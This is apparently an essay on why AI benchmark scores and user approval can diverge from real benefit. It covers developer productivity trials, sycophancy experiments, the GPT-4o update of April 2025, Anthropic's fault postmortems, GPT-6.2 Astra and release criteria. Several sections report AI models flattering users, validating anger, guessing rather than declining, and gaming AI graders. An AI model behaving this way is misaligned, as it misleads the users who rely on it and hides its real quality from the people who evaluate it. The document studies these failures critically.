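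Becker and colleagues' trial had only 16 developers, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. AI also had little to add in this setting, because the developers knew their large, mature projects very well. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers an assigned task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error. The two trials used different tools, tasks and people, so their results don't contradict each other. Becker and colleagues' trial is better evidence about the gap between how AI affects developers' speed and how they think it does, because it measured both for the same developers.

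### Why METR's follow-up could not settle the question

Stronger models have probably reversed the slowdown. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, and the interval for returning developers ran from 38% less time to 9% more.

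METR considers even these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One wrote that they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

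An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20 of the 100 hours. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks where AI helps, the trial covers 70 hours of work, of which AI saves five, or 7%.

The developers' reluctance to work without AI is strong evidence that they were satisfied with it, but weaker evidence that it made them faster, since the developers in the first trial had been just as convinced that it did. METR nevertheless believes, partly from talking to participants, that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before. Nobody can tell from this data whether developers had also become more accurate at judging the benefit.

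Lines of code are a poor measure of how much AI raises productivity. In the first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected task time when AI was allowed, yet they finished later. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher and the first author of *Catastrophic Goodhart*, infers that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Eightfold growth is far larger than 47%, so some of it may well reflect real productivity gains.

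### People who preferred the advice that flattered them

The developers could discover their mistake by timing themselves. With personal advice, there may be nothing to time, and users may like an answer precisely because it isn't helping them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied this using disputes between people.

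Researchers measured how often 11 widely used models took the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

Two randomised experiments then tested the effect on people. In the first, 804 participants read one such conflict and an AI answer that either defended the person who had asked or agreed with the forum. They answered questions as if they were that person. In the second, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues made one version of the chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial models and another less sycophantic. The table compares the two versions on scales from 1 to 7.

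| Participants' ratings | Written scenario | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −0.49 (10%) |
| Quality of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again, so a developer who chose between the two versions based on any of these opinions would choose the sycophantic one. The experiments therefore cast more doubt on user ratings than the METR trial does. The participants were discussing their own lives, and the researchers did not have to guess how satisfied they were.

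The harm is easier to establish in the first experiment, where many outsiders had agreed that the person was wrong. In the second, the effects were smaller, and Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The figures compare the two versions with each other, so they don't show how much the sycophantic version raised people's confidence and how much the other lowered it.

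Text from the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may explain why participants became less willing to make amends. A developer could also measure this omission without asking users, who apparently didn't think less of the model for it.

The figures for how often models take the user's side date from 2025 and may not apply to newer models. The finding that users prefer flattery is less likely to be out of date, because it describes people rather than models. A more capable model could presumably flatter more convincingly. In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o.

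### Small samples, assigned tasks and short sessions

User studies can detect failures that scores for isolated outputs miss, such as a patient never mentioning a symptom or a developer spending an hour checking code. But they cost far more than automatic scores. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, or 29% of the developers' working time, which implies about 490 hours in total. At $150 an hour, the developers' pay alone would be about $74,000. Halving the width of the confidence interval would take roughly four times as much data, which would raise that pay to about $300,000.

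The results also become outdated quickly. METR published its study of maintainers in March 2026, about half a year after the newest model in the study came out. A company that releases a new version every few weeks could not repeat such a study for each one.

Researchers often assign participants a task to keep costs down and make results comparable. Bean and colleagues' participants were not ill, and a person in real pain might describe the symptoms more carefully, or might be too frightened to describe them well. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by using the developers' own work, but the follow-up shows that letting participants choose which tasks to submit can also cause problems.

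Most sessions are short as well. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do straight after a conversation, so the experiments can't show whether anyone later apologised, or whether regular users learn to discount the flattery. Becker and colleagues looked for learning and found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, which is long for a user study but only about a week of full-time work.

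## Case reports from released products

Released products avoid two limits of user studies, because millions of people use them for their own purposes, often for months. But companies publish little of what they learn, so outsiders rely mainly on public complaints and the companies' own explanations to find out that a high-scoring model has disappointed its users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

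OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest company account of a release that went wrong despite good metric scores. It concerns an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trained such updates with reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes meant to better use fresh data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations.

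OpenAI then ran offline evaluations of the model's mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, among other things. Expert testers also talked to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

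OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test seemed to show that users liked the model. Some expert testers, however, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its pre-release evaluations specifically measured it. The testers' impressions were therefore its only reason to hold back the update. OpenAI launched it, citing the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

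OpenAI began rolling out the new version on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

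OpenAI describes something close to a textbook Goodhart effect. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings are informative. But they can also favour agreeable answers, which probably pushed the model further towards sycophancy. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

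Each of the changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. A simplified calculation shows how such changes can still do harm together. Suppose a user describes a rash plan to quit a job. The primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while thumbs ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings have a quarter of the weight and the primary signal has the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.725 to 0.675. Now suppose another team adds a different signal, also with a quarter of the weight, that gives the two answers the same scores as thumbs ratings. On its own, this signal would also leave the honest answer ahead. With both in place, the primary signal keeps only half the weight, and the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65.

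Some of the changes were not reward signals, and OpenAI does not say how the changes were weighted. It also does not describe repeating the training without the thumbs signal, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The thumbs ratings therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but they have not been shown to be the only cause. OpenAI also says that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

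The A/B test was also less independent of training than it may have looked. It counted thumbs ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for earning, so OpenAI should have expected good ratings whether or not the model had become more useful. This resembles metric interference in translation. The test's other measures might not have corrected the error, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred a sycophantic chatbot and were more willing to use it again.

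OpenAI published no figures on user satisfaction after the launch. The average user may have liked the update, while others recognised it as harmful. In that case, the A/B test correctly measured users' immediate approval, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat that approval as enough reason to launch.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers. This is persuasive in hindsight, but testers might feel that something is slightly off about many updates that change a model's tone, including good ones. OpenAI would need to know how often similar doubts had proved unfounded to decide how much weight to give them.

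### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It would explain the known limitations of its updates. The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

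In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to revise how it collects feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Long-term satisfaction is closer to the real target than a thumbs-up, but much harder to measure. A user can rate an answer in a second, but the results of taking advice to quit a job may not be clear for a year, and by then the model that gave the advice has probably been replaced.

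Outsiders cannot easily check these promises, because OpenAI set no threshold at which a concern about behaviour would stop a launch. A possible example of a launch stopped over behaviour came in September 2026. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relays a *New York Times* report that the company scrapped a model because it did not meet safety standards. Even if the report is accurate, OpenAI might have cancelled the model without the 2025 promise, because deception is a serious safety problem in its own right. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether testers who merely dislike a model's tone could stop a release.

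### GPT-5 and the users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. It scored higher than the company's earlier models on mathematics, coding and health benchmarks. OpenAI made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu at the same time.

Many users protested almost at once. They found GPT-5's replies short and cold, and some wrote of GPT-4o as a lost companion. OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again within days, and about a week after the launch it announced changes to make GPT-5 warmer. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. When it announced that date two weeks earlier, the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

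That figure suggests that the protesters were a small minority by then, but it probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o. Only subscribers could choose it, and many people never change a default. Some who had preferred it in August may have given up or got used to its successors. ChatGPT also has so many users that 0.1% of them could still be several hundred thousand people.

There is no good evidence that optimising for benchmarks made GPT-5 colder. The benchmarks did not measure warmth or people's attachment to a familiar model, so they could not have predicted the reaction even if nobody had optimised for them. At the same time, a fault in the system that chose between faster and slower versions of GPT-5 made its answers worse on launch day, and users lost the old model without warning.

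OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, so some users may have been complaining about losing a quality they liked but that did not serve them well. Their approval would then have fallen as the model improved, the reverse of the April case. But a short, cold answer can also be less useful to someone in distress, and the complaints alone are not enough to tell which explanation fits which user.

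### Software faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes a decline in answer quality caused by three overlapping software faults, not by training. Users began reporting worse responses from Claude in early August. Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August, as they became more frequent and persistent.

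- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. From August 5 it affected 0.8% of that model's requests. After a routine change to the distribution of traffic on August 29, the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
- A misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. Some people who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.
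- A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes caused the software to drop the most probable next token. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, which happened to hide this one. They removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the cause.

Anthropic ordinarily checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and tries them on small groups first. These checks missed the decline that users had noticed. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that the company had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

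The size of the routing error helps explain why an average score might not reveal it. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and the model normally gets 80% right. Even if every misrouted question received a wrong answer, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would lower the score by only 0.64 points, well within the standard error of about 1.8 points. If the fault affected 16% of requests and made half of the otherwise correct answers among them wrong, the score would fall by 6.4 points, which is much easier to detect. But the benchmark would have to run while the fault was present and pass through the same routing as users' requests.

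The fault affected some users much more than others. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. One programmer could therefore have repeated problems while a colleague noticed none, and both could report their experience accurately.

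The evaluations had a gap from the start. This is not an example of Goodhart's law, because nobody had selected the faulty software for its high scores. A company that mistook the problem for overoptimisation might have trained less on some metric, which would not have fixed any of the three faults.

Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a test for unexpected characters. Its privacy rules limit when engineers can read conversations that users have not reported, which had made the faults harder to reproduce. It therefore planned to build tools for investigating reports without weakening those rules.

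### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Something similar happened the following spring, although this time some of the changes were deliberate. LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, describes a month of backlash over Claude Code and attributes it to three changes. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from "high" to "medium" to make the tool respond faster. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made the model repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning. On April 16, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, the steps in which it runs a command or opens a file.

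The bug also came from an attempt to save time. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so that they would resume faster. Instead, the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. It withdrew the word limit on April 20, after finding that the limit, combined with other changes to the prompt, had hurt coding quality.

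Anthropic had started to investigate in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, points out that real faults caused the complaints. These were in the harness, the software that surrounds the model, so a benchmark score obtained with a different harness could have stayed the same.

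The lower reasoning effort is a closer match to Goodhart's law than the faults of 2025. Response time is easy to measure and users do value it, but beyond some point a faster answer leaves less time for reasoning. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed this kind of conflict. Anthropic later acknowledged that the trade-off was a mistake. The match is still imperfect, because Anthropic changed a setting only once and never used speed to measure answer quality.

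The word limit case has the best causal evidence of any of these. Anthropic identified a specific instruction, linked it to lower coding quality and removed it. The limit interacted with other prompt changes, so it might do less damage elsewhere.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and its hard-to-follow summaries

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. According to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), it scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Independent scores were also high. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Astra matched Anthropic's Fable on Epoch AI's capability index. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 led at its most expensive setting but tied with Astra at 62 when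 run one setting lower.

People who tried Astra before its release were less impressed. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) describes recurring complaints that the new models got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned assignments early and wrote needlessly confusing summaries. One tester reported that a coding project performed worse after days of attempted improvements. Testers also praised Astra for finding problems other models had missed and for its unconventional solutions.

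OpenAI accepted part of the criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the launch that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". This is better evidence than an anonymous complaint, because companies rarely admit such a weakness while selling a product. Thibault Sottiaux, also of OpenAI, replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch and that some reviewers had missed them. As with Llama 4 Maverick, people may have judged a different version from the one the company released, though here the released version was presumably better.

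Pressure to write less may have made the summaries difficult to read. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens, and the company's prompting guide says that Astra writes more concisely by default. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that the guide also suggests revisiting old prompts that tell the model to be concise. Users who kept such prompts may have been asking an already terse model to write even less.

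The cost per task that these benchmarks report includes tokens but not the reader's time. Astra's output costs $40 per million tokens, so cutting a summary from 400 words to 150 saves about 330 tokens and lowers the reported cost by 1.3 cents. If the shorter version takes a reader paid $60 an hour two more minutes to understand, it costs $2 in working time.

This explanation is plausible but untested. OpenAI has published no experiment that separates the effect of shorter outputs from the rest of Astra's training, and brevity would not obviously explain the loops or abandoned tasks. The usual bias is towards long answers, but an incentive to be brief can also go wrong if nobody checks whether readers still understand the result.

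Mowshowitz instead suggests that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. If training caused this, it would be a Goodhart effect in the strict sense. But Mowshowitz infers it from Astra's behaviour and other people's reports, without access to the training. The claim that most feedback was negative likewise rests on one commentator's reading of the reactions, not on a survey.

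Mowshowitz quotes a score of 37.6% for "alignment" that the research firm SemiAnalysis gave Astra on its GDPx benchmark, four times the previous best of 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz nevertheless considers the model "pretty misaligned" because it often pursues something other than what the user meant. Both judgments can be correct if the "alignment" score covers only part of what a user would expect from an aligned assistant.

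### How much complaints can establish

Complaints come only from people who choose to make them, and a product with a very large number of users will always receive many. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users complained publicly each week, there would be 50,000 complaints, even if everyone else was satisfied. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of average satisfaction. A sudden increase is more informative, particularly if it follows a change that users did not know about.

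Complaints are also more useful when they describe a specific fault. An engineer can look for Thai characters in an English answer, but a report that Claude seems less intelligent this week could have many causes, including a harder question. Even accurate reports can be confusing. In the faults Anthropic investigated in 2025, the symptoms differed across platforms and occurred at different rates, so together they looked like random variation.

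In both Anthropic cases the users who complained were right, but companies have little reason to publish an investigation that finds nothing. Suppose a company makes 100 changes to a product, of which 20 make it worse, and a surge of complaints follows 16 of the bad changes and 24 of the harmless ones. Only 40% of the surges follow a real decline. If the company writes a post-mortem only when it finds a fault, readers will learn about the 16 justified surges and none of the 24 false alarms, and may conclude that complaints are almost always right.

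Some of the false alarms will come from habit. A person who has spent a year learning how to phrase requests for one model may do worse with a better one at first. A company could test for this by letting people compare the two models without knowing which is which, or by asking the same people again after a month. OpenAI could no longer run a clean test with GPT-5 after it restored the old model and changed the new one within about a week. Any later drop in complaints could have come from users adapting or from OpenAI's changes.

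Companies also choose which details to publish. Anthropic gave dates for its 2025 faults and the share of requests affected, so readers can check whether its explanation fits the timing of the complaints. OpenAI was unusually frank about its decision on GPT-4o but did not publish evaluation scores, satisfaction figures, or the size and duration of its A/B test. Outsiders can therefore judge whether its explanation is plausible, but not how large the effect was.

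Releases that raise a score and also please users seldom attract attention, so cases like these cannot show how often optimising for a metric goes wrong. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year and describes withdrawing only the April one. The others may have been improvements, or they may have had milder faults that nobody traced to a cause.

The table sorts the cases by the three kinds of gap between scores and users.

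| Case | Scores missed the problem from the start | Optimising widened the gap | Approval differed from lasting benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes, no specific test for sycophancy | Likely, through thumbs ratings | Likely |
| GPT-5 launch, August 2025 | Likely, for warmth and familiarity | No good evidence | Possible, if users missed being flattered |
| Claude software faults, August–September 2025 | Yes | No | No |
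| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Yes, at first | Partly, by favouring speed over reasoning | No evidence |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Likely, for ease of reading | Possible, through brevity or AI graders | No evidence |

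## What a release decision should rest on

A release criterion is the condition a model must meet before a company releases it to users. The simplest criterion is that a new version's average score on a single automated metric beats the current version's. This rule is quick and clear, but a new version can pass it and still serve some users much worse.

### A higher average that hides a loss

Suppose the telephone company scores its assistant's answers from 0 to 100 and releases any version that gains at least two points. In this invented example, a new version just passes:

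| Question about | Share of questions | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 60% | 70 | 74 |
| Choosing a plan | 30% | 72 | 74 |
| A faulty line | 10% | 66 | 56 |
| All questions | 100% | 70.2 | 72.2 |

If 500,000 customers a month use the assistant, 50,000 of them have a faulty line and now get much worse answers. They may be the customers who most need good answers.

The company can find this loss by scoring each group separately. Its 2,000 test questions include 200 about faults. If the change in score has a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, the average change for faults has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a ten-point loss is obvious. For a group with only 20 test questions, the standard error is 5.6 points, and a ten-point loss could be chance. Small groups therefore need more test questions than their share of the traffic suggests.

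Something similar happened with GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the firm's general index but three points lower on its index of coding agents. The coding score fell mainly because of a 14-point drop on one test, where Sol more often left out key facts. A company that used the general index to choose a model for its programmers would have upgraded to one that scored lower on coding.

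Separate scores for each group don't help with qualities that the metric doesn't measure. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, so breaking down its scores by group could not have revealed the model's sycophancy.

A release rule can also become a target even if nobody trains on the score, because testing many versions against it is another case of best-of-n selection, with the rule as the metric. Suppose a new version must beat the current one by two standard errors. A version that is no better has about a 2.3% chance of passing by luck. If the developers submit 30 such versions over a year and the errors are independent, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will pass.

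### A model that ranks second and often guesses

A company might try to avoid blind spots by averaging many tests into a composite score. A prominent example is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of nine evaluations, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each get a quarter of the weight.

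One of the nine tests has 3,000 factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the correct answer. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the overall index, five points above GPT-6 Astra, but its hallucination rate was 59%. GPT-6 Astra's rate had been 50%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%. Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored nine points higher on the index but had a rate of 11%.

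The table gives estimates for 100 questions based on these rates. Argon answered 48% correctly and Carbon 58%. The table uses an assumed 60% for Astra, whose accuracy was second only to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60 | 24 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

On these figures, more than a quarter of the answers Astra gives are wrong, compared with about 4% of Argon's. A researcher who checks every answer might still prefer Astra, because it gets 12 more questions right. A telephone customer who can't check whether a refund is due would probably be better off with Argon, which would more often decline to answer when uncertain.

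The index hardly reflects this difference. Guessing less counts for 5% of the total, so the gap between 4% and 59% changes the score by only 2.75 points, while Astra leads Argon by about 12 points overall. If the other weights shrank in proportion, guessing less would have to count for about 22% before Argon tied with Astra.

The hallucination rate would be a bad release criterion too, since a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero. The test also gives models no tools, and a product that looks up facts in a customer's account might guess much less often.

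The composite discourages some guessing. Accuracy on these questions counts for 10% of the index, and for a model that knows half the answers and declines the rest, an extra guess is worth making only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. But a developer can gain three points on the index without reducing guessing, by raising coding scores by 12 points, because coding makes up a quarter of the index. A composite is harder to exploit than a single test, but developers can still pursue whichever points are easiest to gain.

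The choice of tests matters as much as the weights. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. Under a release rule such as "within five points of the leader", that open-weight model would have passed on the old version and failed on the new one. The new version may well be better, since private or held-out tests now make up 60% of it. In a review of the new index, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard", where hill-climbing means raising a score (Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*).

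Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index may not apply directly to every use, but considers it more useful than any other single comparison of models. That can be true for someone drawing up a shortlist, but the top-ranked model may still not be the right one for a particular group of users.

### The case for one number

Companies have good reasons to like a single score. It is available within hours, anyone can compare it with last month's, and a manager with a launch date can't easily dismiss it.

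The alternative is often somebody's opinion, and opinions about new features are unreliable. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve, though the teams had presumably believed in all of them. Hands-on impressions can also mislead, as they did the programmers who believed AI had made them faster.

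Adding metrics can make a release decision worse if nobody decides beforehand how to use them. Suppose a new version is no better than the old one, and each metric has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck. With ten independent metrics, the chance that at least one shows an improvement is 22%, and with 20 it is 40%. A team that wants to launch can then present that metric as its main evidence.

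A company can keep most of this discipline without relying on one number if it fixes several conditions in advance. It chooses one goal and a few safeguards, each with the largest loss it will accept. It then releases a version only if:

- the lower confidence limit for the change in the goal is above zero, and
- for every safeguard *i*, the lower confidence limit for the change is above −dᵢ, where dᵢ is the largest acceptable loss.

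When each group has its own limit, a gain on billing cannot make up for a loss on faulty lines, as it can in a weighted average. The version in the first table would fail if the company had set that limit at three points for each group.

These conditions need a lot of data, or they will block harmless versions. With 800 questions about faults and a limit of three points, a version that made no difference would pass about 92% of the time. With ten independent safeguards like this, it would pass them all only 45% of the time. With 2,000 questions for each safeguard, it would almost always pass. The company could instead retest versions that fail, but it should set the number of retests beforehand, because a bad version with a 20% chance of passing each test has a 36% chance of passing at least one of two.

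The more serious objection is that nobody can write a condition for a problem they haven't thought of, so the company also needs people who can stop a launch for a reason that isn't on the list. Developers will also learn where the limits are, and may accept a 2.9-point loss on faults in every release. The company can prevent such gradual losses by comparing each version with a fixed older one as well as its predecessor.

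### A procedure for the telephone company

Official guidance supports combining several kinds of test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, acknowledges that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", although they help when time, expertise or money is short. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another NIST draft, proposes that organisations assess systems with several tests suited to their own goals. Neither document specifies when a company should release a chatbot.

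The telephone company could use the following sequence, which puts cheap tests first so that few candidates reach the expensive ones. The costs are illustrative and assume that everyone's time costs $40 an hour.

| Step | Cost for one release | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap metrics | $20 per candidate | Broken versions and large losses in a group |
| Metric kept out of development | $1,250 for 125 new questions | Gains limited to the tests developers tuned for |
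| Blind ratings | $3,200 for 800 comparisons | Poor tone, missing steps and other gaps in the metrics |
| Hands-on testing | $3,200 for five people over two days | Problems nobody thought to measure |
| A/B test | A month's delay and some risk to customers | Answers that people like but that don't solve the problem |
| Gradual rollout | One or two more weeks | Rare faults and faults in the live system |
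| Rollback rule | Computers to keep the old version ready | Lasting damage from anything the tests missed |
| Rechecking the metrics | $2,000 for 600 customer ratings | Scores that no longer track satisfaction |

#### Cheap metrics and a private one

Metrics work well for identifying bad systems but poorly for ranking good ones. The company should therefore use its similarity score and AI judge to reject candidates that are clearly worse than the current version, overall or for any group, but not to choose among the remaining candidates.

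*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, gives similar advice. It describes automated evaluation as valuable for screening alongside periodic human review, but warns that choosing to automate favours whatever a machine can easily score. Developers should therefore check automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample. The guidance is for outside evaluators who mostly test capabilities, but the warning applies at least as strongly to satisfaction, which is harder to score.

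The next test should use both questions and a metric that the developers have never used. A new metric on familiar questions can reward memorised answers, and a metric closely related to the old one can share its mistakes, as the experiments on metric interference showed. Company staff could check whether each answer contains the facts the customer needs, and tell the developers only whether the version passed. That gives the developers much less to tune for than a score on every question.

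Even a pass or fail result reveals something about the test each time, so the company should replace some of the questions for every release. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that work with images and text (PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*).

#### Ratings from people like the customers

For blind ratings, the company recruits recent customers and gives them realistic problems. Each customer sees two unlabeled answers in random order, one from the current version and one from the candidate. With 800 comparisons, the company has about an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% to 45%. It should recruit extra people who have had a faulty line, and keep the answers' original formatting because real users will see it too.

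Customers can judge whether they understand an answer, but they often can't tell whether it is true, so staff have to check the facts separately. Where possible, participants should also try to act on the answer. The ARIA evaluation programme (NIST, 2025) includes field testing, in which people use an application in realistic settings.

Feedback from real users is scarce for a new product, and researchers have tried to make it go further. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMetrics*, build a metric from fewer than 100 pieces of feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A language model first proposes criteria that might matter for the task, and a search adds suitable metrics from a collection of 48. Then a statistical model, partial least squares regression, combines their scores. If *X* holds the standardised scores, *y* the human feedback and *w* the weights, it chooses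 the weights (scaled to a length of 1) that maximise:

cov(Xw, y)²

The method keeps the metrics with the largest weights and refits the regression. Ryan and colleagues also check that the scores fall when they damage an output and stay stable when they only rephrase it.

With the language model Qwen3-32B as the judge, this metric's Kendall's tau with human feedback was 0.38 for product descriptions, 0.32 for simplified sentences and 0.15 for code completions. An ordinary AI judge reached 0.27, 0.29 and 0.03. The improvement is useful, but a tau of 0.32 means agreement on only about 66% of pairs if there are no ties. The method can also fail: for travel plans, tau was 0.37 with Qwen as the judge but −0.03 with GPT-4o mini. The metric could help the telephone company screen candidates but is too inaccurate to replace customer feedback.

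#### Testers who can stop a launch

Hands-on testers should spend long sessions with the candidate model and try unusual requests. OpenAI wrote in its account of the GPT-4o update that it used its hallucination and deception tests more to track overall progress than to block launches directly. A company can therefore measure a problem, or hear about it from testers, and still release the model if nobody has the power to stop it.

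Testers will sometimes object to harmless changes. The telephone company could also give them the current version, without revealing which is which. If they find the current version "slightly off" just as often, their doubts about the new version mean little. When a tester can reproduce a problem, the launch should wait until somebody has measured how often it happens. A named manager could overrule the testers, but only with a written reason. Over time, the company would learn how often the testers' doubts had been justified.

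### Bing's fault and the choice of a goal for an A/B test

An A/B test measures what real users do, but its results can mislead as badly as an automatic score. In an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, a fault gave users very poor results. Kohavi and his colleagues report that distinct searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad.

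Both numbers corresponded to goals of Bing's top executives, who wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue from each one. To find a better goal for experiments, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of searches in a month into three parts:

Searches = users × (sessions / user) × (searches / session)

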